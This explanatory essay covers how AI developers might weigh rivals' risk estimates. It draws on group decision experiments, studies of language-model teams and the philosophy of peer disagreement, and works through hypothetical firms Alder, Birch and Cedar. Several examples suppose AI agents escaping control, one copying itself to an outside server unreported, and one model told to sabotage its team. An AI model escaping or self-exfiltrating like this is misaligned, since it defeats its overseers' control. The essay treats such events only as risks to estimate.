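Experiments on pairs who decide together found what looks like the opposite error. In *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015) tested people who differed in competence. According to Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015), the researchers put 98 men from Denmark, Iran and China into pairs and gave each pair 256 trials. Both men watched a screen for two short intervals and said which interval had contained a faint target. If they disagreed, the researchers picked one of them at random to make the final decision.

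The better member of a pair was right in about 70% of disagreements, but when he made the final decision, he still followed his partner more than 40% of the time. The worse member was right in 30% and followed his partner about 50% of the time. If these choices were unrelated to who was right on a given trial, the pairs would have settled about 52% of their disagreements correctly, barely better than chance. They could have reached 70% by always following the better member.

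The researchers tried to remove the bias by showing both men how well each was doing, by secretly making the task harder for the worse one, and by paying for correct decisions, but it persisted each time. It did not differ significantly between the three countries.

People can discount advice and also treat unequal partners as equals, and these men did both. When they disagreed, the better men kept their own answer about 60% of the time and the worse men about 50%. If they had kept their answers as often as they were right, the figures would have been 70% and 30%. The gap was therefore 10 points instead of 40, which is the equality bias. The two figures also average 55%, when they should average 50% because only one man can be right in each disagreement. The extra 5 points reflect a preference for one's own opinion.

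Equality bias and self-preference partly cancel for the better judge and add up for the worse one. Suppose Birch is right in 80% of its disagreements with Alder, and Alder's staff behave like these men. They should side with themselves 20% of the time, 30 points below an even split. Equality bias would shrink that gap to 7.5 points, and self-preference would narrow it by another 5, so they would side with themselves 47.5% of the time and treat a far better judge as roughly their equal.

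Which error is larger probably depends on who is responsible for the decision. In the advice experiments, the judge makes her own estimate, sees a number from someone else and is solely responsible for the final answer, all of which lead her to favour her own opinion. The men in pairs made decisions jointly. Bahador Bahrami, the senior researcher, suggested that people share decisions equally to share the blame, and that the better member may not want to leave his partner out. *Making better decisions in groups* reports that members of small groups also match each other's expressed confidence, which hides differences in ability.

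Confidence is an ambiguous signal. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes pairs who outperformed their better member when the two were similarly good at the visual task, but not when one was much worse. The proposed explanation is that people combine what they saw and how reliable they are into a single level of confidence, and a partner can't separate the two. A developer that announces a 10% risk creates the same problem, because others can't tell from the number whether it is based on six months of logs or a hunch.

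In experiments described in *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias*, pairs who first decided privately gave too much credit to the less reliable partner. When pairs skipped the private decision and negotiated immediately, they did better, and the more reliable partner rightly dominated. This counts somewhat against asking companies to record their answers before they compare them. But recorded answers are the only way to find out later who was right, and in a meeting of executives the most senior person may dominate rather than the most reliable.

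Telling everyone to trust themselves more would not help. *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making* mentions an earlier experiment in which testosterone made both members of a pair more self-centred. The better members stopped giving their partners too much credit, but the worse members also listened less, and the pairs' joint performance fell.

### When choosing the better judge beats averaging

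Someone with estimates from two judges can choose one estimate or average the two. Soll and Larrick (2009) compared these strategies using their PAR model, named after the three things that determine which works better: the *probability* of spotting the more accurate judge, the gap in *accuracy* between the judges, and the *redundancy*, or overlap, in their errors.

The effect of each can be worked out from the formulas in Bednarik and Schultze. Let the better judge's error variance, which is the average squared error of a judge with no constant bias, be 1, and let the worse judge's be *m*. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates has an error variance of (1 + *m*)/4. Someone who picks the better judge with probability *P*, and the worse one otherwise, has an expected error variance of *P* + (1 − *P*)*m*. Choosing is therefore better only if

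> P > (3m − 1) / (4(m − 1))

When *m* is 3, the right-hand side is 1. So even someone who is certain which judge is better should average the two judgments, unless the worse judge's error variance is more than three times the better judge's. The table also shows the results when the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

| Worse judge's error variance, relative to the better judge's | Chance of spotting the better judge above which choosing wins, independent errors | The same, overlapping errors |
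|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Averaging always wins | 90% |
| 3 times | Averaging at least ties | 78% |
| 5 times | 88% | 74% |
| 10 times | 81% | 72% |

When two judges' errors are independent, choosing one judge never beats averaging the two if the chance of spotting the better judge is below 75%, however large the gap in their accuracy. The strong students in the grammar experiment would have ranked two tests correctly about 73% of the time. This comparison is rough, because a large gap is easier to spot than a small one, but it suggests that even people who are fairly good at rating others should average in most cases. Choosing is more attractive when errors overlap, as they do among AI developers, whose opinions are far from independent, because a second opinion with the same mistakes adds little.

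Soll and Larrick were surprised to find that averaging two estimates was more effective than choosing one, and their subjects did not favour it. Bednarik and Schultze report that across four experiments, people chose one of the estimates in close to 50% of cases and averaged in about 20%. In most of the remaining cases, they probably gave both estimates some weight, but not equal weight.

Bednarik and Schultze show that unequal weights are best in theory. If the adviser's error variance is 1 and the judge's is 3, the advice should get 75% of the weight. In practice the judge has to guess the ratio, and a bad guess can make weighting worse than a plain average. Suppose a rival's error variance is half of Alder's, but Alder thinks it is one and a half times as large. The effect on Alder's error variance depends on the strategy:

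| What Alder does | Reduction in its error variance |
|---|---|
| Chooses the estimate it thinks is better, which is its own | 0% |
| Gives its own estimate 60% of the weight, as its mistaken rating implies | 56% |
| Averages the two estimates | 62.5% |
| Gives its own estimate 33% of the weight, which is correct | 67% |

Alder gets most of the possible benefit even though it is wrong about which company is superior, as long as it gives the rival's estimate substantial weight. The calculation assumes that both companies' errors are independent and centred on the truth. If every developer underestimates a risk for the same commercial reasons, no weighted average of their estimates will correct the error.

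### Teams of language models

AI systems can make similar mistakes when they work together. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of language models perform as well as their best member. The four models in each team answered separately, discussed the problem for four rounds and then voted.

In one task taken from research on human teams, four models ranked 15 items by their usefulness to survivors of a crash landing on the Moon. The researchers gave one model NASA's reasoning about each item and measured how far the final ranking was from NASA's own, so lower scores are better. The informed model scored about 15 by itself, but its team scored 25.1. The team did no better, at 25.4, when the researchers identified the expert and told the team to start from that model's ranking and change it only for clear reasons. Discussion alone did not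 cause the failure, because teams in which all four models had NASA's information scored 16.2.

Teams also fell short of their expert when they ranked items for survival at sea and candidates for student president, though identifying the expert helped in the election task. Pappu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is following an expert, not finding one. Transcripts from the Moon and election tasks support this, since teams did worse when the other models proposed compromises and better when they deferred. These correlations don't prove that compromise caused the errors. But when the researchers used software to search for better instructions, the search produced an instruction to copy the expert exactly, and the score on the Moon task improved from 23.2 to 16.8.

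The results on five standard AI tests are more mixed. Here the models had their ordinary knowledge, and different models were best on different questions. The last column of the table gives the score a team would get if it followed a model with the right answer whenever at least one of its models had it.

| Test | Best single model | Team not told who was best | Team told who was best on each question | Highest possible score |
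|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Without help, the teams scored below their best member on all five tests, although most of the differences are tiny for samples of 100 questions. When told which model was best on each question, they beat their best member on four tests. On GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500, that information closed more than half the gap to the highest possible score, so finding the expert was a large part of the problem on those three tests. Nobody could give a real team this information, because it comes from knowing the answers.

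Compromise also protected teams, which performed almost as well when the researchers told one model to sabotage its team's ranking. A group that always copied its supposed expert would have no such protection if the expert were mistaken or dishonest. The experiment used models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so stronger models may behave differently.

Pappu and colleagues note that, unlike their teams, human teams in earlier studies could match their expert on such tasks once they knew who the expert was. Yet the men who searched for faint targets saw each other's scores and still didn't defer enough. The difference may be that an expert on survival can explain why a heating unit is useless on the sunlit side of the Moon, while a man who saw a target can only insist that he saw it. A developer can show a rival the logs of an agent that escaped control, but it has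 no such record to support its sense of how models will behave in 2029, so the rival will probably defer to it less on that question, even if it deserves more deference.

### From pairs in a laboratory to companies

Rival companies have less reason than partners in an experiment to be polite or to share the blame. Each makes its own estimate, learns about the other's record secondhand and takes responsibility for its own launches. These conditions resemble those in the advice experiments, so developers are more likely to discount a rival than to give it too much credit. The equality bias is a greater danger inside a company's safety committee or an industry standards body, where members make decisions together. A safety committee might, for example, give a lawyer and a security engineer equal say about how often agents escape control.

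Large sums of money are unlikely to make the ratings more accurate. The equality bias persisted even when researchers paid for correct decisions, and AI companies mostly earn money by releasing products, whether or not their risk estimates are right. Feedback would help less than one might hope, and developers have very little of it. The men in pairs had 256 trials and could see their scores, whereas Alder and Birch have 12 settled disagreements and no settled catastrophes. People also interpret feedback in their own favour. Caltech's *Coming to a Consensus During Risky Decision-Making* describes a study of joint gambles in which players claimed more credit for wins than blame for losses, even when feedback made each player's contribution clear.

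Companies have some advantages over undergraduates. Their safety staff have the technical knowledge to grade a rival's work, which puts them closer to the strong students than to the weak ones. A company can also ask 20 employees to rate the rival separately and average their answers. Averaging would cancel some individual errors, but not those that all 20 share because they have the same employer.

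A better method is to test the judges on questions with known answers and weight them by their scores. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* reports a study that did this with panels of experts on antibiotic resistance in France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. Only four experts across the four panels met the study's standard of statistical accuracy, and none of them were in Spain. In all four countries, weighting the experts by performance gave more accurate and more informative results than weighting them equally. The comparison favours performance weighting, however, because the researchers scored it on the same questions they had used to set the weights. AI developers could be scored this way if they published their predictions before each outside evaluation, but the scores would be a weak guide to how well they judge the risk of catastrophes that no test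 can reproduce.

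## Revising a risk estimate when an equal disagrees

Suppose Alder is planning a large training run, and Alder and Birch disagree about whether it is safe, meaning that no model will break out of Alder's test computers before the training ends. Alder can find no good reason to rate Birch above or below itself on this question, and each company had rated the other an equal before hearing the other's answer. Alder's analysts have a credence of 0.8 that the run is safe, and Birch's have a credence of 0.2.

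### The equal weight view and its three claims

The equal weight view tells both companies to move to 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks the view into three claims:

- *Defeat*: learning that a peer disagrees with you gives you a reason to think you are mistaken.
- *Equal Weight*: this reason is as strong as the reason your own opinion gives you to think you are right.
- *Independence*: any reason for discounting the peer's opinion must be independent of the disagreement itself.

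Two equals who disagree about a risk estimate are like two people whose equally reliable thermometers show 72 and 75 degrees in the same room. The owner of the first can't reasonably go on believing that it is 72 just because that thermometer is hers. She also can't conclude that the other one is broken just because it shows a different number. She would need separate evidence, such as a crack in the glass.

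In *Conciliation without Command*, Chaturvedi and Kashyap apply Christensen's Simple Thermometer Model. You treat your own first answer as a thermometer reading, and ask what you would believe if you knew only the reading and how reliable you are. In their example, Gargi, a logician, is 90% confident that a conclusion follows from its premises, and an equally good logician is 10% confident. Gargi should lower her confidence to 50%. She should do the same if nobody disagrees but she learns, much as in Christensen's drug trial, that a drug has cut her reliability to 50%. By the same reasoning, a peer's dissent should affect a developer much as a bug in its own scoring software would.

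Chaturvedi and Kashyap use this comparison against the philosopher Fabienne Peter, who argues that peers must revise their beliefs because they are accountable to each other. Nobody is accountable to a drug, and people also have reason to revise when they discover that an equally able colleague, now dead, reached the opposite conclusion. If this is right, Alder can't ignore Birch's estimate just because Birch is a hostile competitor or has gone out of business. The estimate is still evidence about the run, even though Alder isn't accountable to Birch.

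The thermometer analogy is imperfect because a thermometer gives only a number, while Alder and Birch also have test results and arguments. Several rival views hold that these should still count after the companies learn that they disagree.

### Right reasons and total evidence

Kelly discusses a case with the same numbers, 0.8 and 0.2, in which two people have exactly the same evidence and it supports a credence of 0.2. The equal weight view requires each of them to move by 0.3, although one read the evidence correctly and the other misread it. Kelly once held the right-reasons view, which says that the person who read it correctly could stay at 0.2, while the other should move all the way to 0.2. The best argument for this view is that two equally strong opinions on opposite sides cancel out, leaving the original evidence, which still supports 0.2.

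Kelly later abandoned the right-reasons view because of cases like this one. A mathematician proves a famous conjecture and is rightly almost certain of it. She shows the proof to one colleague after another, and each independently declares it unsound. She should become less confident, even though the proof is correct, because people can't always tell when they have reasoned well. If the whole profession's dissent should move her, the first colleague's should move her a little. The view is also hard to apply. Alder and Birch each believe they read the evidence correctly, so each will think it is the one that should stand firm.

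Kelly now defends the total evidence view, which counts both the original evidence and the peers' opinions about it. If the original evidence supports 0.2 and the opinions average 0.5, the right credence is somewhere in between. Kelly gives no formula, because either kind of evidence can outweigh the other. A proof is very strong evidence, so one colleague's doubts should not lower confidence in it much. In a close horse race, the only evidence is how the finish looked to each spectator, so two spectators who disagree should suspend judgment.

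The main argument for the view is that splitting the difference can make a badly supported belief seem reasonable. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but two peers misread it, one arriving at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They then settle on 0.8. Kelly finds it hard to accept that 0.8 is now reasonable just because two people who made similar mistakes have shared their estimates.

Defenders of equal weight have two replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. One is that misleading evidence is still evidence. A logician who makes a subtle error in a proof may reasonably be confident in the result if a capable colleague also misses the error. The other reply is that a reasonable response can still produce an unreasonable belief. Jack, who owns five pets, hears a bump in the night and irrationally concludes that there is an intruder in the house. When he finds nobody upstairs,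 he sensibly infers that the intruder is downstairs, but that belief is still unreasonable. Perhaps the two peers also responded sensibly to each other and still ended up with a bad belief. This reply defends the rule, but it doesn't prevent harm from a training run that both companies misjudged.

Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, supports Kelly by tallying what counts for and against a claim. One peer's opinion goes on each side, but the test results go on only one, so the sides don't balance. Weatherson thinks the most promising reply is that this tally counts the test results twice, since the first peer's opinion merely sums them up. Similarly, a detective who knows that a suspect was at the scene of the crime learns nothing more from a witness who saw him nearby. Weatherson thinks a regress defeats this reply. If an opinion replaces the evidence behind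 it, then a further opinion about what that opinion shows should replace it in turn, and so on until no evidence is left.

The two views may suit different people in the same company. Kelly accepts that if you know only what some of your peers think, you should give their opinions equal weight. Alder's directors are almost in that position. They see one figure from their own analysts and another from Birch's, and few of them could interpret the raw results, so they should start from 0.5. The analysts can interpret the results, so they have good reason to review them again in light of Birch's objections. If they find something that both companies accept, the directors should move away from 0.5 in the direction it supports.

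### What a company knows about itself

Lackey agrees that the friends who split the restaurant bill should compromise, but she would let you downgrade a colleague for denying that 2 + 2 = 4. Her position is called the justificationist view because the response depends on how well justified you were beforehand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she argues that you can be surer of your own sincerity, alertness and open-mindedness than of anyone else's, so if somebody has gone badly wrong, it was probably the other person.

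For the training run, this view recommends nearly the same response as equal weight, because no estimate of such a risk is as well justified as simple arithmetic. Alder's knowledge of itself is still worth a little. Say it thinks there is a 2% chance that its own figure is worthless, perhaps because somebody mixed up two data files, and a 10% chance that Birch's figure is worthless, perhaps because Birch is bluffing. If only Birch's figure is worthless, Alder should stay at 0.8. If only Alder's is, it should move to 0.2. Ignoring the small chance that both are, its credence should be

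> 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 + 0.88 × 0.5 ≈ 0.52

Independence permits this adjustment, but it should stay small because this kind of private knowledge is less useful to a group than to one person.

Some philosophers defend steadfastness by appealing to self-trust. They argue that everyone has to reason with their own faculties, so it is reasonable to favour the conclusions those faculties reach. Critics usually reply that a novice also has to use her own faculties but should still defer to an expert. Favouring your own answers over a peer's also leads to the bootstrapping that Elga warned about.

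Other defenders argue that the same evidence can reasonably support more than one credence. Kelly describes two people, one with a credence of 0.7 and the other with one slightly lower, who each recognise that the other is being reasonable. It is hard to see why either must change their credence. That is plausible for small differences, but it doesn't help much when the credences are 0.8 and 0.2. Alder needs an estimate that is accurate as well as reasonable. If two reasonable methods give such different answers, at least one gives a poor estimate for this run, and Alder has no independent reason to think it is Birch's.

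### When each company has secret evidence

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen defends steadfastness by arguing that you may stand firm if you have some insight or evidence that you can't pass on. A peer who lacks it hasn't shown that you misjudged it, and might agree with you if she had it. This argument fits AI companies well. Alder, for example, has logs, failed experiments and early models that Birch has never seen.

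The philosopher Richard Feldman replies that the other side has private evidence as well. In his example, two people with equally good eyesight look out of a window at a university quad. One seems to see the dean there, and the other seems to see nobody. Neither can give the other her visual experience, but both should become much less confident. Alder should likewise assume that Birch has secret evidence, perhaps including the logs of a similar run that went badly. To keep its estimate, Alder needs some reason beyond ownership to think that its secret evidence is better than Birch's.

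Sometimes a company has such a reason. This is Alder's own run, and Alder has seen the early versions of the model. But Alder knew that when it rated Birch. If it still called Birch an equal, it must have thought that some strength of Birch's, such as more careful analysis, made up for not having the logs. If Alder cites the logs again after hearing Birch's answer, it counts them twice. If it overlooked the logs when it rated Birch, it should correct the rating and no longer call Birch a peer.

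Companies can also usually share their secrets, unlike van Inwagen's insights. Alder, for example, could show its logs to an embedded evaluator. If it chooses not to, their secrecy is a poor excuse for ignoring dissent indefinitely. Birch might even treat the secrecy as a sign of danger, since a company with reassuring logs often gains by showing them. The sign is weak, however, because Alder may only be afraid that rivals would copy its methods.

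### Why the answer is not always in the middle

Elga's rule for giving a peer's opinion equal weight, in its most general form, covers credences as well as yes-or-no answers. Alder should set its own analysis aside and ask how often a run like this would be safe when Alder says 0.8 and Birch says 0.2. The answer depends on where the two numbers came from, so it isn't always their average.

In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) derive the correct formula for combining estimates in several situations. Averaging is correct when only one of two analyses applies and you don't know which. For example, Alder's 0.8 might be right for one type of model and Birch's 0.2 for another. If the new model is equally likely to be either type, the credence should be 0.5.

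Now suppose that two companies have separate evidence about the same run. Both began at 0.5. One company's evidence raised its credence to 0.8, and the other's raised its credence to 0.7. To combine them, convert each credence to odds by dividing it by one minus itself, and multiply:

> (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 9.33, and 9.33 / (9.33 + 1) ≈ 0.90

Both companies should become more confident of safety than either was alone. Averaging would instead lower the first company's estimate from 0.8 to 0.75 after it learns that the other company's evidence also favours safety.

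Tammet and colleagues state three conditions for this rule. Both companies' credences must be calibrated, so that 80% of the runs a company rates at 0.8 turn out to be safe. Both companies must have started from the same prior credence. Their evidence must also be independent, so that once you know whether the run is safe, learning one company's evidence doesn't help you predict the other's. Tammet and colleagues note that Easwaran and colleagues (2016) call the rule "upco", short for "updating on the credences of others".

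If both companies relied on the same evidence, their opinions don't reinforce each other in this way, because test results don't become stronger evidence when a second company reads them. The difference between 0.8 and 0.7 must then come from how they judged the evidence, and an estimate close to 0.75 is about right.

Multiplying the odds counts the companies' prior credence twice unless it was 0.5, so the full rule divides the product by the prior odds once. The table shows the results when the companies have separate evidence.

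| Credence in safety that both companies started from | Combined credence from 0.8 and 0.7 | Combined credence from 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.10 |

The bottom row matters most for AI developers. Most training runs so far have ended without a breakout, so a company may well start from 0.9. If so, Alder must have found some evidence of danger to come down to 0.8, and Birch found much more. Together, their findings support a credence of only 0.10, lower than either company's estimate, so a compromise at 0.5 would be far too optimistic.

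Most developers share some evidence and keep some to themselves. The shared evidence should be counted only once, like a common starting point. Suppose that both companies started from 0.5 and that public tests alone would have raised them to two-thirds, or odds of 2. Each then used its own logs to reach its final figure, 0.8 for one and 0.7 for the other. Multiplying their final odds, 4 and 2.33, gives 9.33, which counts the public tests twice. Dividing by 2 corrects for this and gives combined odds of about 4.67, or a credence of 0.82.

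Mistakes about how much two companies' evidence overlaps are most serious near the high levels of confidence that a cautious company would demand. If two companies start from 0.5 and reach credences of 0.97 and 0.95 that a run is safe using separate evidence, their combined credence is 0.998. If they read the same test results, it is about 0.96. The remaining risk is about 25 times as large in the second case, so a company that wanted 99% confidence would go ahead only in the first.

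Kelly gives an example of how easy it is to overestimate the independence of people's opinions. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that colleagues of his generation who had trained at Oxford nearly all accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while those who had trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Each group had learned its view from its teachers, so the number of people who agreed added little evidence.

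A disagreement can also raise your confidence in something you had dismissed. Chaturvedi and Kashyap imagine two equally good students who answer a multiple-choice problem whose options are 23, 25, 28 and 29. One chooses 28 and then learns that the other chose 25. She should become less confident in 28 and consider 25 more likely than 23 or 29. If Alder thinks a model would most likely break out through a network flaw, and Birch thinks it would do so by deceiving an employee, Alder should guard against such deception before addressing routes that neither company named.

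Combining credences is a substitute for combining the evidence behind them. If Alder and Birch can show each other their logs, or let one evaluator read both sets, nobody has to guess how much the logs overlap.

### Whether conciliation is spineless

One of the main objections Elga considers to the equal weight view is that it would require too much suspension of judgment. Intelligent, well-informed people disagree about nearly every important question, so if you must give all your peers' opinions equal weight, you will have to suspend judgment on almost everything. It seems absurd that reason should require such spinelessness. Elga defends the view by answering that most such opponents are like Ann and Beth, who were never peers on the disputed question. Alder and Birch have far more in common, so this answer gives them less reason to discount each other's opinions.

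The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two limits on the loss of conviction. It affects only beliefs that many able people have examined for a long time without agreeing, so you needn't lose confidence that your parents love you. It can also end when the dispute is settled, as the one about the shape of the Earth was. Disputes about a training run should end sooner than disputes about free will, because new test results keep arriving and the run will eventually show whether a model breaks out.

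"Spineless" also doesn't describe a credence of 0.5 very well when the question is about danger. A company that moves from 0.8 to 0.5 now believes that its run is as likely as not to let a model escape. Announcing such an alarming opinion to investors could take some courage.

A related objection is that the view leaves too little room for self-trust. If 99 peers have studied a question, your own careful work counts for only one part in a hundred. Elga accepts this result. If you get one answer to a sum and 99 equally good mathematicians independently get another, you should become extremely confident that theirs is correct.

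### Whether conciliation defeats itself

Philosophers disagree about the equal weight view, so the view seems to require its own supporters to doubt it. Weatherson illustrates this objection with two baseball fans, Apollo and Telemachus, who have the same evidence about whether an injured star will play. Apollo's credence that he will play is 0.7, which the evidence supports, and Telemachus's is 0.3. Apollo has just adopted the equal weight view, so he moves to 0.5. But his friends are evenly split between the equal weight view and the right-reasons view, so by his own rule his credence in the equal weight view should also be only 0.5.

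Apollo's only reason for moving from 0.7 to 0.5 is now the equal weight view, which he only half believes. Under the rival right-reasons view, he could have stayed at 0.7. If he gives each view half the weight, he arrives at 0.6, a figure that neither view supports. His friends also disagree about how to respond to the disagreement over the two views. Supporters of the right-reasons view see no reason to give the equal weight view any credence, so Apollo must split the difference again and lower his confidence in the equal weight view from 0.5 to 0.25. Each further round halves that confidence again, so it approaches zero.

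According to one reply reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia, this shows at most that nobody can reasonably believe the view while so many able philosophers reject it, not that the view is false. Christensen compares the view to a much more modest principle, that you shouldn't keep a belief you formed in ten minutes of casual thought if a thousand people, most of them cleverer and better informed, have thought hard about the question and independently reached the opposite conclusion. That principle could also require its own rejection if enough experts came to oppose it, but it still seems right.

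Elga later argued that people should compromise on ordinary questions but not on the rule for compromising, because fundamental principles must be dogmatic about their own correctness. Weatherson thinks this is backwards. Suppose everyone knows that a basket contains two apples, two oranges and no other fruit, but one person says it holds four pieces of fruit and another says five. Two philosophers then disagree about how that pair should respond. Under Elga's exemption, the person whose sum is obviously correct should give ground, while a philosopher with a complicated and disputable theory may stand firm.

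Supporters of conciliation don't need the exemption if they state their view in credences. The self-defeat argument is most damaging to a rule that tells people to suspend judgment whenever peers disagree. If a supporter instead averages credences, the result depends on how opinion divides. If eight of ten peers have a credence of 0.8 in conciliation and two have 0.1, the average is 0.66, so a supporter can still think the view is probably true. Weatherson's regress would threaten even this figure if every round brought new evidence, but the later rounds mostly consult the same people, who reject conciliation for the same reasons. It isn't clear that their dissent should count again each time.

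Alder can carry its doubts about the theory into its estimate. With a credence of 0.66 that it should move to 0.5, and 0.34 that it may stay at 0.8, it arrives at

> 0.66 × 0.5 + 0.34 × 0.8 ≈ 0.60

So a developer that is far from certain of the equal weight view should still move about two-thirds of the way to the midpoint.

Many objections to conciliation would also imply that Gargi may ignore the drug, which hardly anyone accepts. If evidence of your own unreliability should ever change your mind about the question itself, it is hard to see why a peer's dissent shouldn't. This argument is convincing, but it doesn't settle how far to move, and Kelly could accept it. Weatherson now regards the self-defeat argument as an attack on one important motivation for the equal weight view, not on the view itself.

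### Revising an estimate without giving up a line of research

Conciliation could harm a research community if everyone who came to share a belief also acted on it in the same way. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, can each afford to develop one method of monitoring AI agents, and either company can establish on its own whether a method succeeds. Alder gives method X a 0.7 chance of success and method Y a 0.4 chance, while Birch gives X 0.4 and Y 0.6. If each follows its own opinion, Alder develops X and Birch develops Y, so the industry tries both.

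If the companies average their credences, both give X a 0.55 chance of working and Y a 0.50 chance. If each then develops the method it considers more promising, both choose X and nobody tries Y. Assuming the methods succeed or fail independently, the industry's chance of getting a working method is then 0.55 by the companies' own figures, down from 0.775 if they had tried both.

The loss comes from how the companies choose their projects, not from their agreement. Two companies that agree on estimates of 0.55 and 0.50 can see that they would do better to divide the work. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the scepticism that disagreement can produce concerns what people should believe, not which ideas they should defend or investigate. Researchers often work on ideas that will probably fail. A drug company, for example, tests compounds that its chemists expect to be useless,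 because the few that work pay for the rest.

Dividing the work is harder for competitors, since one of them has to accept the less promising method. People may also work harder on a project if they are convinced it will succeed, so a little stubbornness could be useful to the industry even when it makes a company's estimates worse. But the harm it does depends on the project. Birch mostly wastes its own money if it overrates its monitoring method, while other people may suffer if Alder overrates the safety of its training run. Alder can therefore keep a research team on an approach that Birch considers hopeless, and tell the team to try to prove Birch wrong, while using the revised estimate to judge how dangerous the run is.

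Conciliation does more harm to inquiry when people use it in place of their own work. Elga mentions the temptation to skip the hard thinking and adopt the average opinion of one's peers. If every developer did that, the average would contain no information. Each company should therefore finish its own analysis before it looks at anyone else's.

A company that revises its estimate should publish the original figure along with the revised one. Suppose two companies with separate evidence initially put the probability that a system is safe at 0.8 and 0.7, correctly combine these into 0.90, and publish only the 0.90. A regulator who treats the two announcements as independent findings will multiply the odds again and reach 0.99. The regulator will then estimate the risk at about 1%, when the evidence supports about 10%.

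## Deferring to a developer judged superior

A developer that rates a rival as the better judge of a question has reason to move more than halfway toward the rival's answer, and may be inclined to adopt it outright. Suppose Cedar, a small developer, rates Alder as its superior on whether a training method both companies use will cause a catastrophic failure within a year, and Alder's credence that it will is 5%. Whether Cedar should adopt the same credence depends on what it thinks Alder is better at.

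### Information and judgment

Elga separates two ways in which people usually defer to a weather forecaster they rely on. You defer to her information if you think she knows everything relevant that you know, and more. You defer to her judgment if you think she draws the right conclusions from what she knows. A drunk forecaster may have all the data and misread it. A sober one who reads the data perfectly may still lack an important fact. In Elga's example, you have secretly been seeding the clouds, which makes rain much more likely, and the forecaster, who doesn't know this, gives rain a 5% chance. Instead of copying her 5%, you should set your credence to roughly what hers would be if she knew about the seeding.

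Elga calls an advisor an *expert* if you defer to both her information and her judgment, which is narrower than the everyday meaning of the word. The rule for experts is

> P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H)

H is the claim in question, P is your own set of credences, and P′ is a set of credences that you think the advisor may have. The vertical bar means "supposing that". The left side is your credence in H, supposing that the advisor's credences are P′, and the right side is the credence in H under P′. If Cedar treats Alder as an expert and learns that Alder's credence in H is 5%, Cedar's should be 5% too.

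An advisor is a *guru* if you defer to her judgment but have information that she lacks. The rule for gurus is

> P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H | X)

X is your extra information. P′(H | X) is the advisor's conditional credence, or how confident she is in H supposing that X is true. She can have this credence without knowing whether X is true, just as a forecaster can say how likely rain would be if somebody were seeding the clouds.

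### An incident the leading developer has not seen

Cedar does have information that Alder lacks. One of Cedar's agents copied itself to an outside server, and Cedar has told nobody. Such an incident is eight times likelier if the catastrophic failure is coming than if it isn't. Alder's 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. If Alder learned of the incident and agreed about the factor of eight, its new odds and credence would be

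> (1/19) × 8 = 8/19, and 8 / (8 + 19) ≈ 0.30

Cedar's credence should be 5% under the expert rule and about 30% under the guru rule. If Cedar copies Alder's published figure, it will underestimate the danger by a factor of about six, even though Alder is the better judge and has made no mistake.

The calculation is easy, but Cedar may not be able to tell whether Alder would arrive at 30%. Alder has published its credence in the failure, but not its credences conditional on incidents it has never heard of. The factor of eight is Cedar's own estimate, and Cedar has already decided that Alder's judgment on this subject is better than its own. Alder might have seen agents copy themselves many times and traced it to a harmless bug, in which case its 5% already reflects such behaviour. It might attribute the incident to a badly built test environment at Cedar. Or it might recognise the incident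 as the warning sign its own researchers have been looking for. The table shows how much the result depends on which of these is true.

| How many times likelier Alder would consider the incident if the failure is coming | What Alder's credence would become |
|---|---|
| 1 (the incident is irrelevant) | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 8 | 30% |
| 40 | 68% |

If Cedar thinks Alder is equally likely to choose a factor of 1 or a factor of 8, it should average the two resulting credences, which gives about 17%. The obvious way to resolve this uncertainty is to ask Alder. Cedar could describe the incident as a hypothetical, without admitting that it happened, but Alder's answer would then depend on how well the description captures the details. Sharing the logs would be better. Once Alder has studied them and revised its own estimate, it knows everything Cedar knows, and Cedar can return to the simpler expert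 rule.

### Partial deference

Both rules are for advisors whose judgment you trust completely, and Elga thinks such trust is rarely reasonable. The rules have to hold for every set of credences the advisor might have, including absurd ones such as confidence that it will rain eggplants. Any doubt about whether Alder is the better judge further reduces Cedar's deference.

Partial deference means letting an advisor's opinion guide yours without copying it. To apply Elga's general rule, Cedar sets aside its own analysis of the training method and asks how often such failures happen when a company like Alder puts them at 5%. The best evidence is a record of past forecasts. Suppose Alder has put about 50 events at 5%, and 4 of them, or 8%, happened. Cedar should then treat Alder's 5% as a sign that the true risk is nearer 8%. This correction is uncertain, because 4 out of 50 fits any true rate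 between about 2% and 19%, so Alder's forecasts may have been accurate.

Cedar can correct first for Alder's judgment and then for the information Alder lacks. It starts from 8% instead of Alder's 5%, then multiplies the odds of 8 to 92 by 8 to account for the incident, which gives a credence of 41%. That is about eight times Alder's credence, although nearly everything in the calculation except the incident comes from Alder's forecasts and record.

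Elga applies the same distinction to a person's own future self. Joe had sushi for breakfast and expects to have forgotten it in a year. That shouldn't make him less sure today, because his future self would also be sure if given today's memories. Bob expects that by midnight he will be drunk and confident that he can drive, so he has reason to distrust his future judgment as well. A company that plans to settle a safety question just before a launch can face both lost information and distorted judgment. The engineers who understand an early warning may have left by then, and those who remain may be under pressure to explain it away. A written record of the warning would preserve the information but wouldn't protect their judgment from that pressure.

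### Total Trust

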